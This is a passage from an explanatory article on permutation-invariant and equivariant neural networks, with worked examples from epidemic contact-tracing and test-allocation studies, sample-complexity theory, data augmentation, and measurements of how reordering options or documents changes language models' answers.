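| Ben | 0.1 | 0.89 | 0.03 | 0.100 | 0.031 | 0.069 |
| Cleo | 0.3 | 0.97 | 0.11 | 0.140 | 0.088 | 0.052 |
| Dan | 0.1 | 0.89 | 0.03 | 0.100 | 0.031 | 0.069 |

Ben and Dan are the best people to test. Testing in order of risk would mean starting with Ana, who is the most likely to be infected, but testing her achieves nothing because her probability of infection would stay above one in six even after a negative result.

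The full value of a test is harder to compute. The result stays useful for several days, and if Ben tests positive, the infection probabilities for Ana, Cleo and Dan rise, which could bring one of them over the threshold. Ben's result therefore affects how useful a test on Dan would be. No short formula covers these effects, so Peng and colleagues use reinforcement learning, in which a network tries actions in a simulator and training makes the actions that led to better results more likely.

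### The cluster from one contact's point of view

Peng and colleagues use an infection predictor to estimate p and a policy network to choose the action. The input to both networks describes the cluster relative to a single contact.

For Ana, the predictor reads a table with one column for each of 30 days. Some rows hold her own symptoms, tests and results. Others hold the numbers of people with symptoms, tests and positive results in the cluster. The rest give the size of the cluster, the day, and whether the day lies in the future. The table therefore has the same shape for a cluster of 2 and a cluster of 40. A small convolutional network, which slides the same weights across its input, turns the table into a probability for each day. In tests on clusters of 4 to 32 contacts, which used an earlier version of the table with fewer rows, a randomly chosen infectious case received a higher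 probability than a randomly chosen non-infectious one about 95% of the time.

The policy network gets a smaller table, with Ana's estimated probabilities for the past three days and the next three, her recent symptoms and tests, and the cluster's size, tests and positive results. It returns her action. The office then runs the same two networks for Ben, Cleo and Dan.

An example shows why Peng and colleagues can call the input permutation invariant and the policy permutation equivariant. Suppose that Ben and Dan have symptoms and nobody has taken a test. Leaving out the rows that are the same for everyone, the inputs consist of the contact's own symptoms and the number of people with symptoms:

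| Order Ana, Ben, Cleo, Dan | Order Cleo, Ana, Dan, Ben |
|---|---|
| Ana (0, 2) | Cleo (0, 2) |
| Ben (1, 2) | Ana (0, 2) |
| Cleo (0, 2) | Dan (1, 2) |
| Dan (1, 2) | Ben (1, 2) |

Ana gets (0, 2) in either order, while the list of everyone's inputs moves with the people, and so do the decisions.

The counts discard information that a general equivariant network could use. Suppose that in one cluster Ben has symptoms and Dan tests positive on the same day, while in another Ben has symptoms and tests positive, and Dan has no symptoms and isn't tested. Each cluster has one person with symptoms, one test and one positive result, so Ana's input is the same in both, although two people look infected in the first and only one in the second. Deep Sets with a long enough summed vector could distinguish the two clusters.

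### How well the learned policy works

Peng and colleagues compared the policies on 30 random clusters for each of nine combinations of weights. The scores below are the average points per contact, multiplied by 100, so a score of −102 means an average loss of 1.02 points per contact. The test weight is the number of points deducted for each test.

| Policy | *a* = 0.05, test 0.2 | *a* = 0.1, test 0.1 | *a* = 0.2, test 0.01 |
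|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | −113 | −110 | −102 |
| Threshold rule with the infection predictor | −107 | −131 | −157 |
| Quarantine contacts with symptoms | −114 | −134 | −158 |
| Quarantine everyone | −111 | −215 | −426 |
| US guidelines of December 2020 | −229 | −246 | −311 |
| Quarantine no one | −249 | −249 | −249 |
| Reinforcement learning without the predictor | −228 | −245 | −203 |

The full method does best where the penalty for needless quarantine is high and the penalty for testing is low. In the last column, its loss is 35% lower than that of the threshold rule, which never uses tests. A version of the full method that could not test scored −148, so most of this gain comes from testing.

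In the first column, where tests are expensive, the full method does no better than the threshold rule or quarantining everyone. It scored −113, worse than the −99 of the version that could not test. The full method could also have skipped testing, so its training failed to find a better policy.

The version in the last row matters most for the question of symmetry. It had the same input from one contact's point of view, with the same cluster counts, but without the estimated probabilities. It scored −203, compared with −102 for the full method, and in all nine settings it did worse than quarantining contacts with symptoms. An order-free input was therefore not enough to make reinforcement learning work. Peng and colleagues explain that the reward gives only indirect information about who was infectious, whereas the predictor can learn this from the simulator's records.

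With both weights at 0.1, the full method left contacts outside quarantine for an average of 0.46 infectious days, against 1.20 for the threshold rule. But it imposed more unnecessary quarantine, 4.2 days per contact against 1.8, and used 1.6 tests per contact. A single trained policy handled every cluster size.

A health office may not want to run a neural network for each decision, so Peng and colleagues also trained decision trees to imitate the policy. A tree is a list of yes-or-no questions, short enough to fit on paper, about details such as the days since exposure and the number of contacts with symptoms. Staff apply the same tree to each contact in turn, so this policy is also equivariant. At *a* = 0.1 and a test weight of 0.01, the best tree scored −91 and the full method −95. With both set to 0.2, the tree scored −161 and the full method −133. Each tree was the best of ten or more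 attempts, so its score may overstate how well it performs.

### Estimates on separate phones

A contact-tracing app works without a central table of contacts. Each phone stores its owner's symptoms, test results and health profile, and receives anonymous messages from the phones of people its owner has met. In *Predicting Infectiousness for Proactive Contact Tracing*, each message gives the sender's estimated infectiousness on the day of the meeting, rounded to one of 16 levels. The phone does not receive the times of meetings within a day, so each day's encounters form an unordered collection, and its size varies.

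The network on the phone takes a collection in which each member represents either a day or a group of similar encounters. A day's member holds the owner's symptoms, test results and health profile. A group's member holds the encounters' risk level, how many there were and how many days ago they took place. Five equivariant layers update all the members, and a final network then uses only the outputs for the days to estimate how infectious the owner was on each of the last 14 days. Shuffling the encounters doesn't change these estimates, but the order of the days is kept as a feature.

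A table that behavioural experts adjusted by hand converts today's estimate into a recommendation, from no restrictions to full quarantine. The phone sends its estimates for earlier days as messages to the people its owner met on those days. This is a kind of message passing across the whole population. Since every phone runs the same network, renumbering the people would only renumber their recommendations.

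Because the messages do not identify their senders, it is hard to tell repeated meetings with one person from meetings with several people. Ten meetings with one housemate carry less risk than ten meetings with different people, so simply adding up the risks would overestimate the total. The phones therefore group messages by risk level and time of receipt before passing them to the network, but the grouping is only a guess about which messages came from the same person.

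The researchers compared two versions of the network, the Set Transformer and a variant of Deep Sets that repeatedly takes the maximum over the collection and gives every member a copy. They trained both on about ten million examples from a simulator of individual people, in which they varied the share of people with the app, how careful people were and how often people ignored the advice. An app that changes people's behaviour also changes the encounters its network receives as input, so after the first round of training the researchers ran the simulator with the app using the trained network, collected new examples and trained again.

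The main result concerns the reproduction number, the average number of people whom each infected person infects. An outbreak grows if this number is above 1 and shrinks if it is below. In simulations of 3,000 people, 60% of whom used the app, the researchers compared each method with no tracing at a similar level of contact between people:

| Method | Reduction in the reproduction number |
|---|---|
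| Binary tracing: quarantine every recent contact after a positive test | 12% |
| Set Transformer | 25% |
| Deep Sets variant | 31% |

If the reproduction number is 1.2 without tracing, reductions of this size bring it to 1.06 with binary tracing and to 0.90 and 0.83 with the two networks. The outbreak would keep growing with binary tracing and die out with either network. Far fewer healthy people also went into quarantine with the networks.

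It is less clear which of the two networks is better. The Set Transformer did better when 30% or 45% of people used the app, and the Deep Sets variant did better at 60%. The Set Transformer also stopped improving after the second round of training. The researchers suspect overfitting, since comparing all pairs makes it the more flexible network. The 60% figure is optimistic, because about 84% of smartphone owners would have to install the app to reach it.

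### Ranking people when tests are scarce

The policies so far can test any number of people, as long as the tests are worth their price. In an outbreak, there may be only enough tests for a few people each day. The task is then to rank people and test those ranked highest. Like choosing which contact to call first, this needs an equivariant network that outputs one score per person.

*Controlling Graph Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning and Graph Neural Networks* (Meirom, Maron and colleagues, 2021) applies this to people in a contact network. Each day the policy picks a fixed number of people to test. Only those who test positive are isolated, which removes them from the contact network. Even with 1,000 people and ten tests there are about 2.6 × 10²³ possible choices, but the neural network needs to compute only 1,000 scores, one per person.

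They give an example in which the person most likely to be infected is again the wrong one to test. Ana is infected and has 10 other contacts. Yesterday she met Ben, who has 100, and infected him with probability 0.8. Anyone infected will infect all their contacts tomorrow unless a test removes them first, and only one test is available. If the office tests Ana, her 10 contacts are safe, but Ben infects his 100 with probability 0.8, so the expected number of infections is 0.8 × 100 = 80. If it tests Ben, Ana infects her 10 contacts. With probability 0.2, Ben was still healthy when tested, and Ana infects him later and he infects his 100. The expected number is then 10 + 0.2 × 100 = 30, so the office should test Ben. In general, with m₁ contacts for Ana, m₂ for Ben and a probability of transmission q, testing Ben is better if 2q is greater than 1 + m₁/m₂. At q = 0.5 the office should test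 Ana.

A good score must therefore reflect a person's chance of infection and the consequences of leaving that person in the network. Meirom and colleagues use two message-passing networks to compute this score. One has a single layer and uses the day's contacts, because a disease spreads one link at a time. The other has several layers and uses the contacts of the past seven days, because a positive test changes the probability of infection for people several links away. A third network turns the results into a score for each person.

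The training method also needs a single number estimating how well the whole population will fare. This comes from a similar network that takes the maximum over all the people's rows. The system therefore has an invariant part that estimates the population's outcome and an equivariant part that chooses people.

They trained the policy on random networks of 1,000 people in which a few people have very many contacts. With two tests per day, it kept 52% of people healthy until the end of the simulation, compared with 34% for the best competing method. On artificial networks with the statistics of real contact-tracing data, the figures were 40% and 32%.

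The competitor in both cases used the same ranking network but was trained to predict who was infected, and the office tested the people with the highest predictions. The improvement from 34% to 52% thus comes from training on the outcome of the epidemic instead of on each person's infection. The competitor found more infected people, but they mattered less for the spread, while the policy of Meirom and colleagues learned to find the people who connect different communities. Seeing the wider network also made a large difference. Another competitor, which predicted infection from a few numbers about each person, such as the count of infected neighbours, kept only 13% healthy.

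The same weights can be used on a network of any size. On a network of 50,000 people, 50 times as many as in training, the policy kept 51% healthy and the competitor 21%. On a network of 103,425 people derived from Wi-Fi use in Montreal, with tests for 1% of people at each step, the figures were 40% and 23%. In a densely connected model of Portland, both policies kept fewer than 4% of people healthy. Transfer to larger networks depends on each score needing information only from people a few links away, and Meirom and colleagues warn that it may fail where distant parts of the network affect one another.

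A simpler design can also rank people. *Improving epidemic testing and containment strategies using machine learning* (Natali, Helgadottir and colleagues, 2020) uses the same small network to predict the risk of each of 100,000 simulated people. The network's input is a short history of counts, such as the number of confirmed cases nearby and the number of encounters with confirmed cases, which don't depend on the order of the contacts. People with a predicted risk above 0.995 go straight into isolation. Those between 0.5 and 0.995 are tested in order of body temperature until the day's 100 tests run out, so the tests go to people whose status is in doubt, much as the calculation for Ana and Ben suggests.

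Unlike the other studies, this one trains the network during the outbreak, using only people already tested. With a quarter of the population in isolation, the disease reached 6% to 14% of people by the end of the simulation. Conventional contact tracing with the same number of tests and isolated people let it reach 30% to 89%.

### One test budget for many clusters

*Optimizing Resource-Constrained Non-Pharmaceutical Interventions for Multi-Cluster Outbreak Control* (Peng and Perrault, 2026) uses the cluster simulator again, with up to 40 clusters sharing a limited daily supply of tests. The clusters start at different times and have 2 to 40 members each. Quarantine follows the threshold rule, so the policy decides only about tests.

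A Transformer estimates two values for each person, one for testing and one for not testing, and the difference is that person's score. It allows for any number of people in a cluster. The office pools the scores from all clusters, sorts them, and tests from the top until the budget runs out or the scores are no longer positive. Suppose that the budget is two tests and that the scores are:

| Person | Cluster | Score |
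|---|---|---|
| Ben | 1 | 0.07 |
| Cleo | 1 | 0.05 |
| Ana | 1 | −0.01 |
| Eva | 2 | 0.09 |
| Finn | 2 | 0.02 |

Eva and Ben get the tests. With a budget of ten, Cleo and Finn get tests too, but Ana does not, and six tests remain unused.

The scores depend on the price of a test, which the Transformer receives as an input. A second network takes the state of the whole system as input and can raise this price when tests are scarce. It returns one number for all the clusters, so its task is invariant, while the ranking is equivariant. To keep a higher price from leading to more testing, Peng and Perrault add a penalty during training whenever the estimated values respond to the price in the wrong direction.

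The table below shows results per contact for 20 clusters and 40 tests per day. The penalty is 1 point for each infectious day outside quarantine, 0.1 for each needless day of quarantine and 0.05 for each test.

| Method | Infectious days outside quarantine | Needless quarantine days | Tests | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal share for each cluster, people chosen at random | 0.33 | 1.59 | 12.54 | 1.11 |
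| Ranking at the true price | 0.35 | 1.02 | 3.45 | 0.65 |
| Ranking, with the price found by search each day | 0.36 | 0.99 | 3.35 | 0.64 |
| Ranking, with the price set by the second network | 0.30 | 0.95 | 3.41 | 0.57 |

The full method costs about half as much as random testing, mainly because it uses fewer tests. Random testing uses its whole budget whether or not a test is useful, and its additional tests account for 0.46 of the 0.54-point difference in cost. The number of infectious days outside quarantine is almost the same for both methods, so an office that has already paid for its tests would see a much smaller benefit.

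The three ranking methods all use the same Transformer, so comparing them is more informative about the second network. Setting the price with that network reduces the cost by about 11% compared with searching for the price. It is also four to eight times as fast, because the search has to recompute the demand for tests several times a day.

Ranking people by separate scores has a weakness that a larger budget would not remove. The method computes all the scores before any of the day's results arrive, so it cannot take into account that a test on Ben makes a test on Dan less informative. Several people in one cluster may score highly even though testing each of them would give much the same information about how infectious the original case was.

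### What the experiments leave untested

All these outbreaks are simulated, under assumptions that favour the methods. In the model of Peng and colleagues, everyone stays in quarantine when told to and contacts never infect one another, which makes the simple threshold optimal. The policy is also tested on the same disease parameters it was trained on. Peng and Perrault keep these assumptions, and say that their model leaves out imperfect compliance. The phone study allows for people who ignore advice, but it tests its networks in the simulator that produced their training data. Meirom and colleagues give their policy the probability of transmission for every contact, which a health office would have to estimate. The policy tolerated some error in these probabilities, and its performance began to suffer only when their average was more than about 40% higher than in training.

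None of these experiments compares an equivariant network with an otherwise identical one that is not equivariant. The single-galaxy network has no information about the cluster, reinforcement learning without the predictor has no infection estimates, and the main competitor of Meirom and colleagues is trained for a different goal, but all three still treat every member alike. Peng and Perrault use the same Transformer in all their learned methods and do not state whether it has positional encodings, which would make its scores depend on the order of the contacts.

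The phone study comes closest. Its researchers also tried linear regression and ordinary fully connected networks, and report that neither did better than a set of hand-written rules, but they give no figures. The fully connected networks, and possibly the linear regression, also received encounters that a fixed procedure had already combined into a list of standard length. If that procedure ignored order, as a count or an average does, those networks were also invariant to the order of the encounters.

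The simulator of Peng and colleagues would make a direct test straightforward. A fully connected network with a similar number of weights could take the whole cluster as a table padded to 40 rows, including the same infection estimates, and choose all 40 actions at once. Training it with and without randomly reordered clusters would show whether it could learn the symmetry from examples. Researchers have made such controlled comparisons in simulated games, but not in these outbreak studies.

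## What is gained by building the property in

The usual argument for an invariant or equivariant network is that it should need fewer training examples. The right answer for a cluster does not depend on the order of its rows, but an unrestricted network can compute many functions that do depend on it. Building the property in excludes these wrong functions before training, so training selects from a smaller set.

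In some tasks the right answer depends on the order of the inputs. Where it doesn't, excluding order-dependent functions does no harm as long as the network can still represent the right function, and the universality theorems for Deep Sets and equivariant layers show that wide enough networks can. It is less certain that having fewer candidate functions reduces the number of training examples needed. *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models* (Elesedy and Zaidi, 2021) points out that earlier theory bounded only the worst case. Such a bound can show that the smaller class of functions does better on some distribution of data, but that distribution may not be one that occurs in practice. Training might also arrive at order-independent functions without the restriction, which would then gain nothing. For linear models, the paper proves that the restriction improves generalisation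 and calculates by how much.

### Averaging over all orderings

Janossy pooling makes a network invariant by averaging its outputs over every ordering of the members. The same operation, called group averaging, works on any finished predictor f:

f̄(x) = the average of f(Px) over all n! permutation matrices P.

For an equivariant predictor, one puts each list of outputs back into the original order before averaging, so the terms are Pᵀf(Px).

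Averaging removes the order-dependent part of f, which is f⊥ = f − f̄. The layer with weights (1, 2, 0, 1) has the average (1, 1, 1, 1), so its order-dependent part has the weights (0, 1, −1, 0).

Now suppose that the label is y = f\*(x) + noise, where f\* is invariant, the noise has mean zero and is independent of x, and every ordering of the members is equally probable. (Statisticians call this last condition exchangeability.) Then

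E(y − f)² = E(y − f̄)² + E(f⊥)².

This follows from squaring y − f = (y − f̄) − f⊥ and taking the expected value. The noise averages out of the cross term, which is then proportional to the expected value of (f\* − f̄) × f⊥. For any given set of members, f\* − f̄ has the same value in all n! orderings, while f⊥ averages to zero over them. Since the orderings are equally probable, the product also averages to zero.

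Averaging therefore never raises the expected squared error, and it lowers the error by exactly the mean square of the order-dependent part. For the layer above, with independent features of variance 1, the reduction is 0² + 1² + 1² + 0² = 2. The result holds for any predictor, including a neural network, however it was trained.

A few orderings are enough for most of the gain from averaging. Averaging over p random orderings, as in Janossy pooling, leaves an expected 1/p of the order-dependent error, so ten orderings recover 90% of the gain.

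Averaging a predictor over all orderings can make it worse, even when the target is invariant, if the rows are not exchangeable. Suppose the task is to report the highest probability in the cluster, and the clerk always lists contacts from highest to lowest. A predictor that copies the first row is always right because it relies on that order. Its average over all orderings is the group mean, which for the four contacts is 0.275 instead of 0.6. Shuffling the rows before training and before use makes them exchangeable and removes the shortcut.

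### Ten members and 31 training sets

A linear model shows how large the gain can be. The data are N labelled sets, each containing ten numbers drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. The label is a multiple of the set's sum, plus noise with variance σ².

Ordinary least squares fits ten weights, one per row. Its excess error, meaning the expected squared error beyond the unavoidable noise, is 10σ²/(N − 11). With N = 31 sets, that is half the noise variance σ². An invariant linear model must give every row the same weight, so it fits only one. Its excess error is σ²/(N − 2), or about 0.034σ² with 31 sets.

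One can also fit the ten weights freely and then replace each with their mean. By Elesedy and Zaidi's theorem, this reduces the expected excess error by 9σ²/(N − 11), here 0.45σ², which leaves 0.05σ². The 9 is the number of independent ways ten weights can differ from one another.

| Training sets | Ten free weights | Ten weights, averaged after fitting | One shared weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |
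| 31 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.034 |
| 101 | 0.11 | 0.011 | 0.010 |
| 301 | 0.034 | 0.0034 | 0.0033 |

(Excess error as a multiple of the noise variance.)

The model with one shared weight does as well with 31 sets as the model with ten free weights does with 301. The difference shrinks as data accumulate. At 301 sets all three excess errors are small compared with the noise, so someone with that much data may not care which model they use. But with 9 to 11 sets, the expected error of the model with ten free weights is infinite.

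The reduction is larger for an equivariant task. With ten outputs, one per member, a free linear map has 100 weights and the tied-weight layer has two. When the free map is fitted to 31 sets, its excess error summed over the outputs is 100σ²/20 = 5σ², and averaging the map over permutations removes 98σ²/20 = 4.9σ².

### Is the property worth n! times as much data?

In the linear example, an invariant learner did as well as an ordinary one with about ten times the data. This gain is far smaller than the number of orderings of ten members, 3,628,800, even though each labelled set implicitly labels all its reorderings.

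The n! claim does have a theorem behind it. Tahmasebi and Jegelka (2023), in *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression*, studied kernel ridge regression, which predicts the value of a new input from its similarity to the training inputs, with a penalty on functions that vary too sharply. If the similarity measure ignores order, the excess error is at most a constant times

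(σ² V / (n! N))^(s / (s + D/2)),

where V is the volume of the space of inputs, D is its dimension (members times features), and s says how smooth the target is, roughly how many derivatives it has. Without the symmetry the n! is missing. They also proved that no method can beat this rate by more than a constant factor, so each labelled set really does count as n! sets.

The conditions are that all sets have the same size, that the features range over a bounded smooth space, and that s is greater than D/2. For ten members with one feature each, the last condition means more than five derivatives. For 40 contacts with ten features each, it means more than 200, which is a strong assumption about an outbreak. Invariance also doesn't change the exponent, so the error falls at the same rate as sets are added.

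The theorem and the linear example agree once one counts functions. The data a learner needs depend on how many independent functions it has to fit, and the gain from invariance is the ratio of all those functions to the invariant ones. Tahmasebi and Jegelka proved that this ratio tends to n! as the functions become more complicated. For simple functions it is far smaller. Díaz, Drusvyatskiy and colleagues (2025), in *Invariant Kernels*, give the number of independent invariant polynomials of each degree, which allows the comparison for ten members with one feature:

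| Highest degree | All polynomials | Invariant polynomials | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 2 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 66 | 4 | 16.5 |
| 3 | 286 | 7 | 41 |
| 5 | 3,003 | 19 | 158 |
| 10 | 184,756 | 139 | 1,329 |
| limit | | | 3,628,800 |

(The counts include the constant. The linear example left it out, so its ratio was 10 to 1.)

The ratio reaches half of 10! only at about degree 300, where an unrestricted polynomial in ten variables has some 2 × 10¹⁸ coefficients. No data set could determine that many coefficients, so the full factor of 10! is never reached in practice for sets of ten elements. *On the Sample Complexity of Learning under Invariance and Geometric Stability* (2021) gives a similar result for kernels on a sphere, where the effective gain grows with the number of samples and approaches the number of transformations only in the limit.

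Even so, the practical gain is not small. The number of linearly independent invariant polynomials of a given degree does not grow with the number of members, provided there are at least as many members as the degree. With one feature, there are four of degree up to two: a constant, the sum, the square of the sum and the sum of squares. For the four contacts, their values are 1, 1.1, 1.21 and 0.47. For a cluster of 40, an invariant quadratic still has only four coefficients, compared with 861 for an unrestricted one.

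The same four coefficients can apply to clusters of every size, so one can fit them to clusters of 5, 12 and 40 people together. Díaz and colleagues prove that a simple least-squares fit of this kind is optimal up to constants. They assume that one polynomial rule holds at every size, in the sense that adding a row of zeros leaves the answer unchanged, as it does for a total.

### Reordered copies of the data

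The alternative to restricting the network is data augmentation, which trains an ordinary network on reordered copies of the labelled sets. A set of n elements has n! orderings, so the number of copies could be a problem.

Tahmasebi, Weber and Jegelka (2026), in *Data Augmentation*, show that a few random orderings are enough for most purposes. Suppose that the learner fits r independent functions, of which r_inv are invariant, to N labelled sets, and that it receives each set in K random orderings. The error from limited data is then, up to constants,

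r_inv/N + r/(N K).

An invariant learner would have the error r_inv/N, and the remaining order-dependent part of the error is r/(N K). Once K is about r/r_inv, further copies reduce the error little. This is the ratio in the table above, which also measures the benefit of invariance. A set of ten members therefore needs roughly 17 orderings for quadratic functions and 41 for cubic ones, instead of all 3.6 million.

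The theorem covers projection estimators, which estimate each coefficient separately as an average over the data. For these estimators, augmenting the data gives the same result as averaging the fitted predictor over the same orderings. This is not true for ordinary least squares, because the augmented copies also change the estimated correlations between features, and it is even further from true for a neural network. For networks, the theorem gives reason to be optimistic about small K, but its numbers are only a guide.

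If the learner's functions are rich enough, exact invariance requires averaging over all n! orderings. For simpler classes of functions, a small subset can be enough. For example, averaging over the four cyclic shifts of the four contacts (1234, 2341, 3412, 4123) turns the weights (1, 2, 0, 1) into (1, 1, 1, 1), because each weight is applied to each row once. These shifts are not enough for functions that involve products of two members, because neighbouring rows stay neighbours, counting the last row as next to the first.

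*Achieving Approximate Symmetry Is Exponentially Easier than Exact Symmetry* (Tahmasebi and Weber, 2025) compares how many runs of a network are needed to make it exactly or approximately symmetric by averaging. Exact symmetry takes a number of runs proportional to the number of transformations. Approximate symmetry takes a number proportional to the logarithm of that number, with a factor that depends on the allowed error. A set of 40 members has about 8 × 10⁴⁷ orderings, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 110.

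The conclusion that approximate symmetry may be preferable in practice is too broad for sets. It rests on a result about averaging a given predictor with fixed weights, whereas Deep Sets is exactly invariant by design and needs only 40 encodings for a set of 40 elements. Permutations are a favorable case because building in exact symmetry adds almost no computation, while obtaining it by averaging takes a prohibitive amount.

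Augmentation also leaves a single trained network only approximately symmetric. *Boosting Data Augmentation with Stochastic Weight Averaging* (2026) cites a proof that an infinite ensemble of networks trained on fully augmented data is equivariant in expectation, but this does not guarantee that any one network is. Averaging a network's predictions over orderings brings it closer to symmetry. In a small experiment with rotations, *Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate* (Adly, 2026) found that an augmented network with such averaging matched the symmetric one exactly. They matched because training had also averaged the outputs over all rotated copies, so the two models did the same calculation.

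*The Geometry of Invariant Learning* (Bouyahia, LeBlanc and Marchand, 2026) bounds the difference between training error and test error under data augmentation. The bound grows with the distance between the augmented and original data distributions, the model's dependence on individual examples, and its sensitivity to the choice of transformations. Stronger transformations reduce the dependence on examples but can increase the distance and the sensitivity. If the members of a set are exchangeable, reordering them doesn't change the distribution, so the distance is zero. It is greater than zero if the original data lists the members in sorted order.

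*Transversal Pooling Neural Networks* (King, Mixon and colleagues, 2026) describes a further advantage of restricted networks, using images as the example. A network trained on rotated copies has to learn a separate edge detector for each orientation, while a rotation-invariant network needs only one. Similarly, a fully connected network that takes a cluster of 40 contacts has to learn separately for each of the 40 rows that a fever five days after exposure is a bad sign. Deep Sets learns this once, and the cluster gives its encoder 40 examples to learn from.

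### Reasons that do not concern data

With unlimited training data the argument so far would lose its force, but three others would remain.

**Built-in symmetry holds exactly even in regions of the input space that training never explored**, as Lippmann and Hamprecht (2026) stress in *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning*. They write about rotations, but the same reasoning applies to permutations, because the proof for a tied-weight layer or for self-attention does not depend on the data. A network trained with permutation augmentation has learned to ignore order on clusters like those in its training set. When a new variant produces clusters with unfamiliar symptoms, the network's predictions may become less accurate and also start to depend on row order. An equivariant network may be just as wrong about the new variant, but it will make the same mistakes in every row order, up to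 rounding.

**One set of weights fits every group size** because the members share weights. Suppose that a fully connected network has 40 input rows, with unused rows filled with zeros, and that every training cluster had at most 20 people, entered from the top. The weights for rows 21 to 40 were only ever multiplied by zeros, so the data produced no gradient to change them. In a cluster of 30, the last ten people would be processed with weights close to their random starting values. Deep Sets applies the same trained encoder to all 30 people, though its answer may still be poor at an unfamiliar size.

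**Nobody's treatment depends on their place in the list.** Ben and Dan have identical records, so an equivariant network must give them identical outputs. A network trained with data augmentation comes close, but a threshold can turn a small discrepancy into a different decision. If the network estimates a probability of 0.16 for Ben in row 2 and 0.17 for Dan in row 4, and the office quarantines anyone above one in six, only Dan is quarantined. The two differ only in their position in the list, which depends on the order of data entry or, if the office sorts the list alphabetically, on their surnames.

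An office that uses an equivariant network can promise, before seeing any predictions, that a person's position in the list will not affect their score. This helps when people ask why they were treated as they were. But the promise is narrow, because a network that uses postcodes can treat neighbourhoods differently and still be equivariant. The surrounding program can also make order matter again. If it cuts clusters off at 40 rows, it drops the people listed last. If one test remains for two people with equal scores, it may give the test to the one with the smaller row number, which a lottery would avoid.

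### What it costs

An equivariant layer can represent fewer functions than an unrestricted one, and King and colleagues ask whether those functions still include a good approximation to the target function. That depends on the architecture. Deep Sets needs a long enough summed vector to approximate the target function, and message passing cannot distinguish two separate triangles from a ring of six nodes, however wide its layers are. Equivariance also rules out useful components such as positional encodings and causal masks.

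Building the property in can increase or reduce computation. Díaz and colleagues note that constructing invariant polynomials by averaging each term over all orderings takes at least n! operations. They instead use the elementary symmetric polynomials (the sum of the members, the sum of all products of two, and so on), for which the work grows only in proportion to n. Bouyahia and colleagues list heavy computation among the reasons for preferring augmentation, but they have in mind image networks, which need an extra dimension for each type of transformation. A Deep Sets layer needs no such dimensions. Computation increases when the network has to compare members with one another, but the number of weights in a fully connected network also grows with the square of the number of rows if its hidden layers grow with the input.

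Training may also become harder. An unrestricted network can pass through order-dependent functions on its way to an invariant one, while a network with tied weights must stay invariant throughout. Tahmasebi and Weber mention the common argument that letting a model violate the symmetry slightly helps optimization. King and colleagues argue instead that a smaller search space can speed up convergence. Neither effect follows from the theorems above, which concern the best fit to the data, not how training reaches it.

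## What happens when a network has to learn the property

Whether ordinary training leads a network to a function that ignores order is a question for experiments.

An early comparison, by Zaheer and colleagues, tested networks on adding up the digits in a set. Deep Sets did much better than two recurrent networks, which update an internal memory after each digit. All three networks had similar numbers of layers and weights. They trained on 100,000 sets of at most 10 digits, labelled only with the sum, and the test sets had up to 100 digits. An answer counted as correct only if it rounded to the true sum.

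A recurrent network could solve this task by keeping a running total, which ends at the same number in any order, but it did not learn to do so in training. The experiment can't show that order was the obstacle, because the test sets were also longer than the training sets. No network had been trained on a total above 90, and a recurrent network that makes a small error in each update makes 100 such errors on 100 digits. A cleaner test would keep the members fixed and change only their order. Vinyals, Bengio and Kudlur had already shown in *Order Matters* (2015) that the order in which a recurrent network receives a set affects how well it learns. For input sets, they proposed a network that reads the members through attention, so its summary does not depend on their order. They searched for good orderings only when the output was a set.

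### How much language models' answers depend on order

Language models, the order-sensitive networks in wide use today, must account for word order, so they have positional encodings and usually a causal mask. Nothing in this design makes them treat the four options of a multiple-choice question, or five documents from a search, as unordered. They can only learn to do so from their training text.

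A test of this has to account for the option labels, which only mark position. If "Paris" moves from option A to option C, a model that still picks Paris should change its answer from A to C. Researchers therefore translate each letter back into its option and check whether the model picks the same option in every order. The flip rate is the share of questions for which it doesn't.

In *Same Evidence, Different Answer*, Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli (2026) measured flip rates in May 2026 for 18 models that accept both text and images. They reordered five kinds of material, ran each question in six orders, and collected more than 400,000 answers.

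| Model | Answer options | Text passages | Ranked documents | Images | Text and images mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro 3.1 | 11% | 13% | 8% | 10% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 13% | 24% | 11% | 13% | 26% |
| ChatGPT 5.5 | 9% | 23% | 26% | 15% | 24% |
| Qwen3.5-VL, 27 billion weights | 27% | 34% | 29% | 26% | 38% |
| Qwen3.5-VL, 0.8 billion weights | 79% | 72% | 41% | 35% | 84% |
| Average of all 18 models | 36% | 41% | 26% | 24% | 50% |

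Some of these flips have nothing to do with order, because a model can answer the same prompt differently when asked again. Paruchuri and colleagues measured this by sending two Gemini models the identical prompt six times. On medical questions with several text passages, Gemini-Pro changed its answer on 11% of questions without reordering and on 20% with it. The smaller Gemini-Flash changed its answer on 15% and 21%, so most of its flips were noise. On the answer options of a hard knowledge test, reordering accounted for about half to three quarters of the flips. The table therefore overstates the effect of order, but this control covered only two models, so it doesn't show by how much for the other 16. The table also misses flips that would appear only in a seventh ordering.

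Stronger models flip less often. The rank correlation between ability and flip rate was −0.95, partly because a model that always picks the right option cannot flip. Seven models also stated their confidence while they read the evidence for medical questions. For all seven, the stated confidence understated the risk of a flip, by 9 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.7 and by 62 for ChatGPT 5.4-mini.

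Hanna and Feng (2026) show in *A, B, C, or Stable?* that a simple bias, such as a tendency to pick the first option, does not fully explain why language models change their answers when the options are reordered. They gave four models 1,140 questions from MMLU, a test covering 57 academic subjects, and rotated the options so that each one appeared in every position. GPT-4.1 mini changed its answer on 20% of the questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 on 23%, Qwen2.5 7B on 31% and Llama 3.1 8B on 55%. On 1,172 easier school science questions, the rates ranged from 6% to 30%.

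They then measured how much a model's accuracy depended on the position of the right answer. For Llama, the standard deviation across positions was 5.6 points. An instruction to reason before answering cut it to 0.8, so average accuracy barely depended on position, but Llama still changed its answer on 53% of the questions when the order changed.

The order of documents in a prompt also affects a model's answers. In *Stable-RAG*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave Llama and Qwen models a question and five documents from a search, one of which contained the answer, and tried all 120 orders. The answers varied substantially, even among the orders that put the document with the answer first. The five documents totaled under 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words), so the models' known difficulty with the middle of long texts does not explain the result.

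### Long lists of options

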